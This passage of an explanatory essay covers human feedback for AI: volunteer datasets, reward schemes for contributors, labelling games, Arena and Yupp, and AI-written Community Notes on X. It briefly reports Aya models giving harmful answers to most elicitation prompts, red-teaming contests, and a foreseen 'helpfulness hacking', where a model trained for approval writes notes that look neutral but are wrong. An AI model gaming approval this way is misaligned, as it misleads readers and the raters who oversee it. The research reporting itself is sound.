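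Üstün and colleagues trained versions of the model with one more data source at a time to find out what each added. The volunteers' examples, added last, improved the model's open-ended answers, as judged by GPT-4. But when the researchers raised the share of these examples to 25% of the training run, the model generally did worse than with the other mixes. That run used each example more than 30 times, and the researchers suspect that the model had begun to fit them too closely. On this evidence, a small set of human examples can improve a model that has plenty of other data, but repeating the examples doesn't make up for having few of them.

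The examples also didn't teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. In English, Arabic and Hindi, it gave harmful answers to 89% to 90% of prompts designed to elicit them. The team reduced this to between 4% and 11% by training the model on refusals that an earlier version of Aya wrote when given safety instructions.

### When a few people write most of the data

Volunteers contribute unevenly. The 625,000 tasks at OpenAssistant average about 46 per person, but Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the messages. They warn that the data over-represents these users' values and interests.

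In Aya, the typical language had 15 contributors, but in 12 of the 65 languages, the five most active people wrote everything. In Zulu and in Sindhi, one person did all the writing and editing. Peer review, which protected the data in other languages, couldn't work there because nobody else was available to correct the text.

One Aya contributor made 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Arabic, more than many languages have in total. This person misunderstood the format and used an extract from a text as the prompt and the next part of the text as the answer. A model trained to imitate such examples learns to continue a passage when it should respond to a request. The mistake matters mainly because the person made so many entries.

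Most of a volunteer's writing habits are harder to spot because they aren't mistakes. Suppose one volunteer writes half of the answers in a language and likes to finish with a proverb. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the patterns in its examples, so the model may end many of its answers with proverbs too. Speakers of that language might find this charming or tiresome, but nobody asked them whether they wanted it. The same can happen with how formally the model addresses a stranger, which regional words it uses and how bluntly it disagrees.

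Rankings spread the influence more evenly, because other people judge a prolific writer's replies and each person gets one vote on a given set. But even if the votes on each set are merged fairly, someone who ranks 2,000 sets has far more influence than someone who ranks 20. Adding more regular contributors wouldn't necessarily help if they resembled each other, and OpenAssistant's survey suggests that most of its contributors were young men.

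Heavy contributors are useful because they have had time to learn the guidelines, whereas the average Aya contributor was active on only five days. Some languages would have no data without heavy contributors. A project could limit how many examples it uses from each person. This would be easy in English, where Aya had 130 contributors, but in Zulu it would discard most of the data without adding another point of view. Adding other points of view would require recruiting more Zulu speakers.

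### What developers use now

Developers still draw on both datasets, but some keep the volunteers' questions and discard their answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the training of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-parameter version used about 2.27 million examples for its first stage of fine-tuning, including 6,800 prompts from OpenAssistant and 98,597 from Aya. Another model, DeepSeek R1, generated new answers to these volunteers' prompts, with step-by-step reasoning.

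The Aya prompts still seem useful. In a small trial, adding them with the new answers raised a model's average benchmark score from 39.2 to 41.9, although the model also had more data to learn from. This fits with how much AI has improved. In 2023 a careful volunteer could often write a better answer than an open model, but by 2025 a strong model could usually write a more thorough one in seconds. People were still a good source of prompts that reflect what people want to ask.

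Olmo 3's preference data didn't use human rankings either. For each of 200,000 prompts, the team took one answer from a large model and one from a much smaller model in the same family, and labelled the large model's answer as better without anyone comparing the two. The method relies on the large model being generally better, and on the contrast between two answers mattering more than how good either is. Training Olmo 3 to imitate the large model's answers had made it worse, while training on the contrast improved its reasoning.

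This makes sense for mathematics, where the larger model is right more often. It makes less sense for tone or values, because a model's size is weak evidence of whether people would endorse its manner on reflection. *Olmo 3* later used a language model as the judge for open-ended chat. People still influence the result through the judge's training, but it is much harder to tell which people.

Commercial AI companies also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers in their own fields. As models improve, their remaining errors are often ones that non-specialist volunteers can't spot, and few specialists will spend weeks marking answers without pay. Even the Aya project, which relied on volunteers for its examples, paid professionals to compare its finished models.

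Volunteers' own writing is most valuable in languages with little other training data. *BYOL* (2026), a project to adapt language models to neglected languages, used Aya's 688 examples in Chichewa, a language widely spoken in Malawi, to build a Chichewa model. Its researchers knew of no large set of human-written instructions devoted to either Chichewa or Māori, so they supplemented the examples with machine translations of Aya data from English, French and three other European languages. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a small Turkish model built from scratch, Aya's Turkish examples were one of several public sources that together supplied 27% of the fine-tuning text. Large language models generated much of the rest, and another model scored their output before the developers used it.

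## Points, prizes and free access: what contributors get in return

OpenAssistant and Aya used points and contributor leaderboards. Projects also offer cash, in-game money or free use of expensive AI models. The choice of reward affects the data, because people who want a reward do more of whatever earns it.

### What each reward encourages

The simplest reward is one point for every vote or message. Suppose a contributor can read two answers carefully in a minute, or glance at them in five seconds, before voting. Careful reading then earns 60 points an hour, and glancing earns 720. A leaderboard built on these points tends to put the people who read least near the top, so a project that uses one needs a separate way to catch bad work.

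Contributors have less reason to rush when their points depend on other contributors' approval. OpenAssistant held back some points until other volunteers had judged the work, so a reply earned more if it later compared well with other replies. But a newcomer may leave before those points arrive. Contributors can also exploit reviewers' preferences. Aya's reviewers favored longer examples, so anyone who noticed could have won approval by padding.

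Aya gave contributors certificates as well as scores and leaderboard places. A certificate has some value outside the project, for instance on a student's CV. It also gives people less reason than a leaderboard does to churn out examples, because they don't compete with each other for it.

Some projects award points for making a model fail. This encourages people to look for weaknesses that ordinary use might not reveal for months, but it also tempts them to report failures that never happened. Cash attracts people who have no interest in the subject and gives people a reason to cheat.

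Arena's main reward, free use of expensive models, doesn't depend on voting. Visitors ask questions they want answered, which is good for the data, but they see both answers before voting and can leave without doing so. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, counted more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Voters gain nothing by choosing one answer over the other, so they have no reason to misreport their preference, but also no reason to take much care over it.

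### Paying people to agree

Projects often check contributors by comparing their answers with everyone else's, but rewarding agreement can give contributors a reason to vote against their own judgment. Suppose a contributor thinks the shorter of two answers is better, but has noticed that longer answers usually win and sees an 80% chance that the longer one will win this time. If matching the majority earns ten points, an honest vote earns two points on average, and a vote for the longer answer earns eight.

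If everyone reasons this way, minority views disappear from the data. If seven people in ten prefer the long answer and three prefer the short one, honest votes would split 7 to 3, a gap of about 147 points on Arena's scale. If the three instead vote for the answer they think the majority prefers, the result is 10 to 0. The Bradley-Terry model has no finite best-fitting gap for that result, because a larger gap always makes it more probable. A reward model trained on many such votes would predict that almost everyone prefers long answers.

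The ESP Game gave players points for typing the same word as a partner, and it still produced useful labels. Two strangers who see a picture of a dog will probably both type "dog", and neither has to hide an opinion to do so. Rewarding agreement works much less well for questions of taste or values, where a developer needs to know how many people disagree.

One way around the problem is for the operator to mix in some items with known answers and base rewards only on those. Contributors who can't tell which items count have to answer all of them carefully, but they lose nothing by giving an unpopular opinion on the others.

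### Can rewards spoil an interest?

Even a well-aimed reward may do harm if people already enjoy the activity. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. Santy and colleagues describe the classic experiment, which Mark Lepper and colleagues published in 1973. The researchers divided preschool children who liked drawing into three groups. They promised and gave the first group a reward for drawing, gave the second an unexpected reward, and gave the third nothing. Later, when no reward was on offer, the first group chose to spend significantly less time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also slightly worse.

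The children who got a surprise reward kept their interest, so the harm seems to come from expecting a reward rather than receiving one. One explanation is that people infer their motives partly from their own behaviour, so a child who has drawn for a prize concludes that the prize was the reason for drawing. Another is that a promised reward makes a free choice feel like an obligation.

Santy and colleagues argue that the same thing happens on paid annotation platforms. As interest fades, the platforms raise pay and tighten control, and workers respond by finishing tasks as fast as they can, for example by pasting in a chatbot's answer. The researchers would use outside rewards sparingly, to get people started, and they cite Wikipedia and Reddit as places where people do good work without pay. The comparison is limited because Wikipedia's editors choose their own subjects, and few people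 would compare 500 pairs of chatbot answers for fun.

Santy and colleagues also cite several studies as evidence that pay works. In one, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led crowdworkers to do more work, but not better work. In another, Ho and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses for good work could raise quality, provided that extra effort made a difference on the task.

These results don't contradict the drawing experiment. Its most striking finding was about what children did after the rewards stopped, whereas the crowdwork studies measured what people did while they were being paid. Overjustification is therefore a small concern for a company that needs 10,000 labels by Friday and a larger one for a project that hopes to keep the same Zulu speaker for three years. Rewards also can't reduce people's interest in a task if they had none to begin with.

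### Unpaid players against paid crowdworkers

A fantasy game called LIGHT allowed a fairly direct comparison between players and paid crowdworkers. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) set out to improve a chatbot using the conversations players had with it. Paid crowdworkers had written dialogue for an older dataset from the same fantasy world.

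The game gives each player a character, a backstory and a location. The player then talks to a model-controlled character for six turns each. An automated "dungeon master" awards stars for acting by ranking the player's line against lines from its training data according to how well each fits the scene. A line in the top 1,000 earns three stars, and one in the top 100 earns four. Stars count towards a leaderboard, and 11 in one conversation earn a badge. This is close to rewarding agreement, since a line scores well if a model finds it likely, and a brilliant but unexpected reply might get one star.

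The researchers trained models on each group's dialogue and tested how often the models could pick a player's actual next line from 20 options.

| | Unpaid players | Paid crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13,188 | 1,052 |
| Lines written by people | 230,992 | 110,877 |
| Relative cost per line | 1 | About 5 |
| Accuracy after training on equal amounts of dialogue | 83.6% | 80.6% |
| Accuracy after training on all the dialogue | 86.0% | 80.6% |

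For the players, the researchers counted only the cost of online advertising to attract them. Reaching 80.6% accuracy cost more than eight times as much with the crowdworkers' dialogue as with the players'. Training on both sets together gave the highest accuracy, 87.2%.

This test favoured the players' data, because its conversations came from the game. In a test on crowdworkers' dialogue, adding all of the players' lines to the training data raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 87.7%, or from 82.4% to 83.5% for locations new to the model. In the live game, players were 1.3 percentage points more likely to start another conversation after talking to a model trained partly on players' lines, with a margin of error of 0.7 points.

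The two groups also talked about different things. Players used the word "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers, and "smiles" almost 13 times as often. They mentioned peasants and fields half as often. Shuster and colleagues observe that crowdworkers were more willing to discuss dry topics such as taxes or last year's harvest. That hardly matters in a game about quests, but a developer who wants feedback on answers about tax might struggle to get it from people who came for fun.

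Players and paid crowdworkers also responded differently to a small model and a larger one. The larger model contradicted itself and strayed off topic less, yet players were about three points less likely to carry on after talking to it. Crowdworkers who tried both models flagged the larger one's lines as repetitive or boring more than twice as often, but gave the two almost the same overall score. Crowdworkers will sit through a dull conversation because they are at work, while players leave. A developer who chose the model that kept volunteers playing longest would therefore have chosen the smaller one, despite its additional mistakes.

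The stars were a useful guide to quality, even though they rewarded predictable lines. Models learned more from high-scoring conversations than from the same number of low-scoring ones. But discarding the low-scoring conversations made the final model slightly worse.

### Points for catching mistakes

LIGHT's players earned stars for playing along with a model. *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning* (Yadav, Tomar and colleagues, 2024) describes GAP, a game in which players try to make a model answer incorrectly. A player sees a photograph, asks a question they expect the model to get wrong, and marks the answer correct or wrong. If the player marks it wrong, the next photograph appears. Otherwise, the player can keep asking questions until two minutes have passed. Each session has ten photographs.

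Five of them are simple scenes that the model can describe without mistakes. On these, the game sometimes instructs the model to include a small error in its answer, and a player who marks that answer wrong gets 20 points. The other five are more complicated, and players earn nothing on them because the game can't check whether the answers are right. Players don't know about the split.

The scoring discourages false alarms without penalizing them. Suppose half the answers about simple photographs contain a planted error. Someone who marks the first answer to every photograph as wrong will earn about 50 points a session (five photographs × 0.5 × 20 points). Someone who keeps asking until they see a real error can get close to 100.

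The planted errors also give an estimate of how far to trust players' verdicts on the complicated photographs:

P(answer is wrong, given that the player says so) = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of answers with a planted error, c is the share of planted errors the player catches, and f is the share of good answers the player wrongly marks as bad. If p is 0.5, c is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the result is 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%. The researchers accepted questions that scored above 80%. A player who marked every answer as bad would score 50%, and the game would discard their questions.

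The calculation assumes that players are equally careful with both kinds of photograph. Yadav and colleagues admit that players might learn to recognise the simple ones and enter nonsense for the rest, though manual checks on samples of the data had not found this.

A game on the messaging app Telegram attracted more than 50,000 players within a few weeks. It had a weekly leaderboard, $150 cash prizes and a promise of cryptocurrency later. Many of the players already used cryptocurrency, and the researchers found they preferred cash and tokens at first, although the leaderboard motivated them too. Because the game offered all these rewards together, we can't tell from its popularity how much each one contributed.

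The team then trained a small model on 2,683 of the players' questions, using correct answers that its own staff wrote and a language model polished. On 1,000 other questions from the game, the model's score rose from 0.147 to 0.477 (the paper also gives 0.447). GPT-4V, a much larger model, scored 0.637. The small model improved on six of ten standard benchmarks and got worse on four, mostly by small amounts. The players had found real weaknesses, and training on their questions reduced them.

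Public red-teaming contests offer a similar reward for finding safety problems. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 attendees took timed turns with chatbots from eight companies. They scored points when judges accepted that a chatbot had done something it shouldn't, such as giving false information or revealing a secret. A contest like this can show that a failure is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter one, because the contestants are unusually skilled and are trying to cause failures.

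*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) had players catch each other's false statements instead of a model's. One player, the author, writes a true or false claim based on a Wikipedia page. Another, the voter, sees two claims and has to spot the false one. The voter starts with 120 points and loses some with every second that passes and every clue they ask for. A voter who takes 30 seconds, loses another 30 points for a clue and then answers correctly keeps 60 points, and the author gets the other 60. If the voter answers wrongly, neither gets any. An author therefore does best with a claim that is hard to judge but can still be worked out.

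The game produced 12,968 claims, and voters were right about 80% of the time. The claims had fewer giveaways than those in FEVER, an earlier dataset written by crowdworkers. In FEVER, phrases such as "did not" often revealed the answer, and a false claim might be as crude as "Tipper Gore was created in 1048". But the game's players were Google employees, so it isn't clear that the public would have written equally good claims.

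Authors also got points when voters liked their claims, which was meant to encourage interesting writing. Overall, voters liked true claims slightly more than false ones. But in science and technology they liked 46% of the false claims and 32% of the true ones, so a false claim was more likely to earn the bonus.

### Labels in place of adverts

Many mobile games let players watch an advert in exchange for in-game money. Zhou (2024), in *GameLabel-10K*, replaced some of these adverts in the strategy game Armchair Commander with a labelling task. Players chose which of two AI-generated images better matched a written prompt, completing five comparisons at a time.

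Some pairs were checks, in which one image came from a completely different prompt. Players' earnings depended only on their accuracy on these pairs, so they could follow their own taste on the others. Players who did badly on the checks went back to watching adverts. Zhou had also tried allowing ties, but some players then chose a tie every time, even when one image was clearly better.

In three weeks, 188 players supplied slightly under 10,000 usable labels. The developer gave up about $8 in advertising revenue, less than a tenth of a cent per label. That figure excludes any effect on the value of the in-game currency. Zhou tried to measure this effect but got no clear result.

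The labels were cheap, but the players were careless. After adjusting for better players staying longer, accuracy on the planted checks was 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Players would score about the same if they looked properly two times out of three and guessed the rest. Zhou suspects that many didn't read the prompt, and suggests a timer that stops people from answering too soon. *Fool Me Twice* used a timer to hurry players instead, because its designers found that a deadline made the game more fun.

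Sixteen players did nearly half of the labelling, and one of them labelled more than 2,000 pairs. Work was similarly concentrated at OpenAssistant and Aya, but these players had never set out to help an AI project. Zhou trained an image generator on the preferred images and found, judging by examples, that it followed prompts better. But its image quality fell, which Zhou attributes to training on AI-generated pictures.

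### Yupp, which paid for comparisons

The startup Yupp tried to build a business on rewarding people for the kind of votes that Arena gets for free. It opened to the public in June 2025 and let people compare answers from more than 500 models at no charge. According to Telecom Live's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*, users could also earn credits by saying which answers they preferred.

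Yupp planned to attract the public with free use of AI models and sell AI companies evaluations based on that use. It signed up more than 1.3 million users, and some AI companies paid, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). But on 31 March 2026, less than a year after launching, Yupp announced it was closing. Constantin notes that it had raised $33 million.

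Yupp's founder, Pankaj Gupta, said the company had not found strong enough demand for its product. In a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, he wrote that it was "best to acknowledge what's not working early". Users had until 15 April to download their data, and investors were to get back whatever money remained.

The startup newsletter Failory, in *paid to use ai*, gives two more reasons. AI companies were turning to PhDs and other specialists for feedback, so public votes were useful to them but not essential. Users also got tired of comparing answers. Seeing several side by side is exciting the first time, but most people eventually want one that works. Yupp itself had added a feature called "Help Me Choose".

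The move to specialists can't be the whole explanation, because Arena's revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026. Arena had a two-year head start and a leaderboard that AI companies already quoted when they launched models. It also didn't have to reward each vote. None of this shows whether Yupp's credits made its votes better or worse, since a company can collect good data and still fail to find enough buyers.

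### Who profits from Arena's votes

Arena started selling evaluations in September 2025. Its annualised revenue was $30 million that December and reached $100 million nine months after sales began. Constantin points out that customers pay by usage, so this income is less secure than subscriptions would be. Investors seem unworried. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena also uses the votes in its own products. The research firm Sacra describes one, Max, which is trained on millions of votes to choose which model should answer a given question.

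Arena presents this as a fair exchange. Visitors use leading models for free, and anyone can see the rankings. Angelopoulos tells voters that they are "guiding AI towards your values" and compares taking part to voting in a democracy. The $100 million a year is also only about $10 for each of Arena's more than 10 million monthly visitors, before Arena pays for computing or staff. Many visitors probably get more than $10 worth of answers, which they wanted anyway.

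Voting on Arena is arguably unpaid labour, because the evaluations the company sells would be worth little without the votes. Angelopoulos has said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human labelling, and someone who casts hundreds of careful votes is doing much the same job as a paid annotator. Yet voters own no share of the company, which is worth $3.1 billion and belongs to its founders and investors. The comparison with democracy is also generous, since citizens can vote a government out but Arena's visitors have no say in what the company sells or to whom.

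How fair the exchange is depends partly on whether voters know that the company makes money. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that many people don't, and still think of it as something like an open-source project. This probably matters little for a visitor who casts one vote after getting a free answer, but it matters more for enthusiasts, some of whom may believe they are giving their evenings to a university research project.

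Paying for each vote would be a poor remedy because people who read less could vote more and so earn more. Arena could instead offer benefits that don't depend on the number of votes, such as telling contributors clearly which companies receive their data or releasing more of it promptly. The French arena compar:IA already does the latter, but with public money.

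## Community Notes: publishing what opposing sides both find helpful

Community Notes is a volunteer fact-checking scheme on X, which launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021, when the company was called Twitter. It uses bridging-based ranking, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, so a large group can't simply outvote a small one. The main reward for contributors is permission to write notes, which they earn by rating other people's notes in line with the eventual result. They get no prizes or free AI.

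### From rating notes to writing them

To join, a user needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*). New members can rate notes but not write them.

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a locked library and says the city has closed all its libraries. A contributor who has earned the right to write notes might add, with a link to the city's website: "The photo shows one branch during repairs in 2019. The city's website lists 14 open branches." At first only other contributors can see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If the note reaches "helpful" status, it appears under the post for everyone on X. Otherwise it is marked "not helpful" or, much more often, stays at "needs more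 ratings".

Since September 2022, each contributor has had a score called Rating Impact, which rises when their rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New members need a minimum score before they can write notes, which rewards them for agreeing with the final outcome. Writers lose the right if at least three of their last five notes end up as "not helpful".

In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that the score had made people conform. After the score was introduced, the share of raters on the smaller side of the political divide fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who stayed on that side moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also attracted fewer notes than other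 posts.

The researchers conclude that people in the minority began rating notes the way they expected the majority to. The score could also have made people fairer, because a fair rater also relies less on which side a note favours. Elon Musk also bought X that autumn, and in November the company began showing notes directly under posts. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate these causes, but fairer rating doesn't easily explain the fall in notes on controversial topics.

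### The formula

In the pilot, the notes with the most "helpful" ratings won, according to Mohammadi et al. (2026). Contributors tended to approve of notes by people on their own side, so X switched to a formula that allows for this:

predicted rating = baseline + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The baseline is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and leniency is how much more or less generous a particular rater is. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. Contributors don't declare their politics, so a program estimates all these terms by searching for the values that best reproduce the ratings. It places two people far apart if they keep disagreeing about the same notes.

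*Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains that the method, matrix factorisation, comes from systems that recommend films. Jay Baxter, who led the machine learning work on Birdwatch, says in *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team, that he had previously worked on recommender systems. Film sites use the viewpoint term to find films that suit a particular person's taste, whereas Community Notes uses it to remove the effect of raters' viewpoints and ranks notes by the helpfulness that remains.

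Imagine two notes on the library post. Note A has the correct facts but adds that the mayor's opponents are liars. Note B gives only the facts. Fix the baseline plus leniency at 0.3 for everyone, and give the mayor's supporters a viewpoint of +1 and the opponents −1. On average, supporters give note A 1.0 and opponents give it 0.2:

1.0 = 0.3 + helpfulness + note viewpoint

0.2 = 0.3 + helpfulness − note viewpoint

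Adding the two lines gives 1.2 = 0.6 + 2 × helpfulness, so note A's helpfulness is 0.3 and its viewpoint is +0.4. Both sides rate note B 0.7, so its helpfulness is 0.4 and its viewpoint is 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from supporters | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from opponents | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Overall average if four raters in five are supporters | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Note viewpoint | +0.4 | 0 |
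| Note helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Note A has a higher average than note B but a lower helpfulness score. If supporters made up 99% of the raters, note A's average would rise to 0.99, but its helpfulness would still be 0.3.

The real calculation also penalises large values, which limits the effect of a few ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty on leniency and helpfulness as five times the penalty on viewpoints. When a difference in viewpoint could explain a set of ratings, the program therefore tends to attribute them to viewpoint, and a note needs approval from both sides to score highly. The penalty also lowers the score of any note with few ratings. With the penalty, note B would score slightly below 0.4.

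### What the working system adds

That small difference would matter, because a note currently needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to appear. A note at −0.08 or below counts as "not helpful", and a note in between needs more ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), of X's own team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note also needs about ten ratings to appear.

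X has added several safeguards to the formula. According to *Gaming Consensus*, it looks for groups of accounts that rate together, predicts whether a note's status will soon flip, and makes provisionally helpful notes wait while they collect more ratings. X also holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, even if most are positive. Some of these measures are meant to resist brigading, but simulations suggest the system is still vulnerable to it.

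X also checks notes against ratings from randomly sampled raters. Most ratings come from people who chose to rate that note, often because they care about the subject. If a note does well with them but badly with a random sample, its support probably came from an unusual group. This is a risk because Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more polarised than the rest. In their simulations, removing even a small fraction of these raters substantially changed which notes appeared. A random sample of contributors still includes only people who signed up, so it can't show what the wider public would think.

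The system can miss some kinds of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X places everyone on a single line because extra dimensions might pick up accidental patterns in the data, though X expects to add dimensions as the data grows. Two people who agree about politics but disagree bitterly about cryptocurrency could be close together on a line that mostly separates left from right. A note that both left-wing and right-wing cryptocurrency enthusiasts like would then appear to have support from opposing sides.

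Outsiders can investigate all this because X publishes the code and the data. By December 2025 the data covered more than 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings.

### Accuracy, sharing and delay

Notes about COVID-19 and vaccines seem to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Matthew Allen and others examined such notes and found 97% of them entirely accurate. This is a favourable subject because contributors can draw on plenty of authoritative sources. Accurate notes would be harder to write about a war that had just started.

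Notes also reduce sharing. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) combined similar posts that had no note into a "synthetic control" to estimate how a noted post would have spread without its note. Reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues (2024) estimated that notes reduced spread by 62% on average, and found that they roughly doubled the odds of the author deleting the post.

These effects depend on how quickly a note appears. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, whereas one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found that from September 2025 to March 2026, human-written notes that got a verdict waited a median of 6.3 hours for it. The average was around 21 or 22 hours, and about one in ten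 took nearly two days. These waits are measured from when the note was written, so the delay since the original post is longer.

Most notes never appear. In the same seven months, 8.9% of human-written notes reached "helpful" status and 79.5% were still waiting for more ratings. A shortage of raters is at least as important a cause of these delays as disagreement among raters, the explanation given by Columbia Journalism Review. In June 2026, 54% of the notes in the queue had fewer than ten ratings, too few for a note to appear however favorable they were.

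### Agreement and truth

Columbia Journalism Review makes the more basic objection that corrections needing support from both sides will often fail on the topics that divide them, leaving falsehoods about those topics unlabelled. If a politician invents a crime figure and the politician's supporters rate every accurate correction as unhelpful, no correction will appear, and readers can't tell whether nobody checked the post or one side blocked the correction. The R Street figures fit this concern, since only 5.7% of human-written notes about politics appeared, although some of the rest may have been worse notes.

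The formula can also fail by publishing a false note that both sides believe, because it only combines the raters' opinions.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include members of X's Community Notes team, defend the requirement. They argue that large parts of the public distrust professional fact-checkers, and that a note with broad appeal is more likely to inform people about a contentious subject. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted notes written for a specific post more than generic misinformation warnings.

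This is a good reason to prefer note B to note A, since a correction that insults half its readers probably won't persuade them. It is a weaker reason to show nothing when no note satisfies both sides, because the false post keeps spreading. The requirement makes sense if one wrongly published note would damage trust more than several missing ones. That may be true for a platform that wants both sides to keep reading its notes, but people misled by the crime figure still don't see a correction.

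### Models write, people rate

Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 that language models should write notes alongside people, while people alone would rate them. The ratings would then train the models, a process they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work like this:

1. Developers train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different types of rater would judge a new note.
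2. They feed the predicted ratings into the bridging formula to estimate the note's helpfulness.
3. They train the writing model to produce notes with a high estimate.

Ordinary RLHF would reward note A if most annotators liked it. This process would reward the version that both sides were likely to accept.

The researchers also foresee problems. A model trained for approval might learn to write notes that look neutral and well sourced but are wrong. The researchers call this "helpfulness hacking". The model might also settle into a single, "optimally inoffensive" style. Large numbers of machine-written notes could overwhelm the raters or discourage human writers. To help raters spot mistakes, the researchers suggest having one model attack a note while another defends it. To counter blandness, they suggest rewarding models for trying new approaches as well as for approval.

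X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Users flag the posts that AI writers may work on, and the notes are labeled as AI-written. A new AI writer is first tested on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and enough must score well with a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful. After that, the number of notes it may publish depends on its hit rate, which is helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by total notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers would struggle to meet this standard, since 10.4% of their notes with enough ratings are helpful and 9.0% are unhelpful, a hit rate of about 1.4%.

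AI accounts soon wrote about half of the notes that appeared. An early analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that appeared each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to the news site Indicator, which objected that a tiny group now held power meant for the community. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, replied that people "clearly value notes from AI writers". By June, X's own AI system, the Community Writer, was producing 52% of the notes that appeared, although X had once presented itself as a neutral host. Volunteers still decide which notes appear.

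### Two evaluations of AI notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system declined 29.0% of the posts, which it judged unlikely to mislead anyone, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

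The R Street Institute compared 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts with every human note on X over seven months. The two studies seem to contradict each other on how often notes appear.

| | Li and Bakker: AI | Li and Bakker: human | R Street: AI | R Street: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,614 | 1,332 | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Reached "helpful" and appeared | 13.1% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Reached "not helpful" | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
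| Helpful share of all verdicts | 92% | 81% | 89% | 69% |

Much of the difference in R Street's comparison probably comes from AI writers working on more promising posts. They only see posts that users have flagged, while people can write about anything, including obscure posts that few raters will visit. Li and Bakker's human notes were also on flagged posts, and they appeared twice as often as human notes in general.

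Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite bias. Their AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the formula lowers the scores of notes with fewer ratings. To correct for this, the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 for helpfulness and human notes 0.18. With these scores, 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have appeared, a difference too small to rule out chance.

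When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, they gave them the same rating 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, they rated the AI note higher 54.4% of the time. This modest advantage is equivalent to about 31 points on Arena's scale and is much smaller than R Street's figures suggest.

The advantage also varied with raters' politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes with neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 higher with right-leaning ones. The AI writer's sources may be part of the reason. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, and X in 4.2%, compared with 18.7%.

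In both studies, raters who disliked a note were more likely to say the post didn't need one if AI had written the note. A model can check a fact accurately but misjudge whether anyone wants it checked. The AI writers corrected jokes and memes as if they were claims. One note in R Street's data correctly pointed out that a politician was in Germany, although the post was about what people had said at a conference there.

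R Street also calculated that AI notes used 304 ratings per published note, compared with 908 for human notes. It projects that 7,040 AI notes without enough ratings would yield 6,193 more published notes if people rated them. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that these notes would be published as often as those that had already received enough ratings.

### When volunteers' ratings train the writer

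X has now put much of the 2025 proposal into practice. The Community Writer drafts notes with two models, the standard Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok trained further on what people previously found helpful. Another customised model predicts whether each draft will reach "helpful" status and discards the weak ones. After publication, the system checks each note's ratings every minute and can delete a failing note after as few as three ratings.

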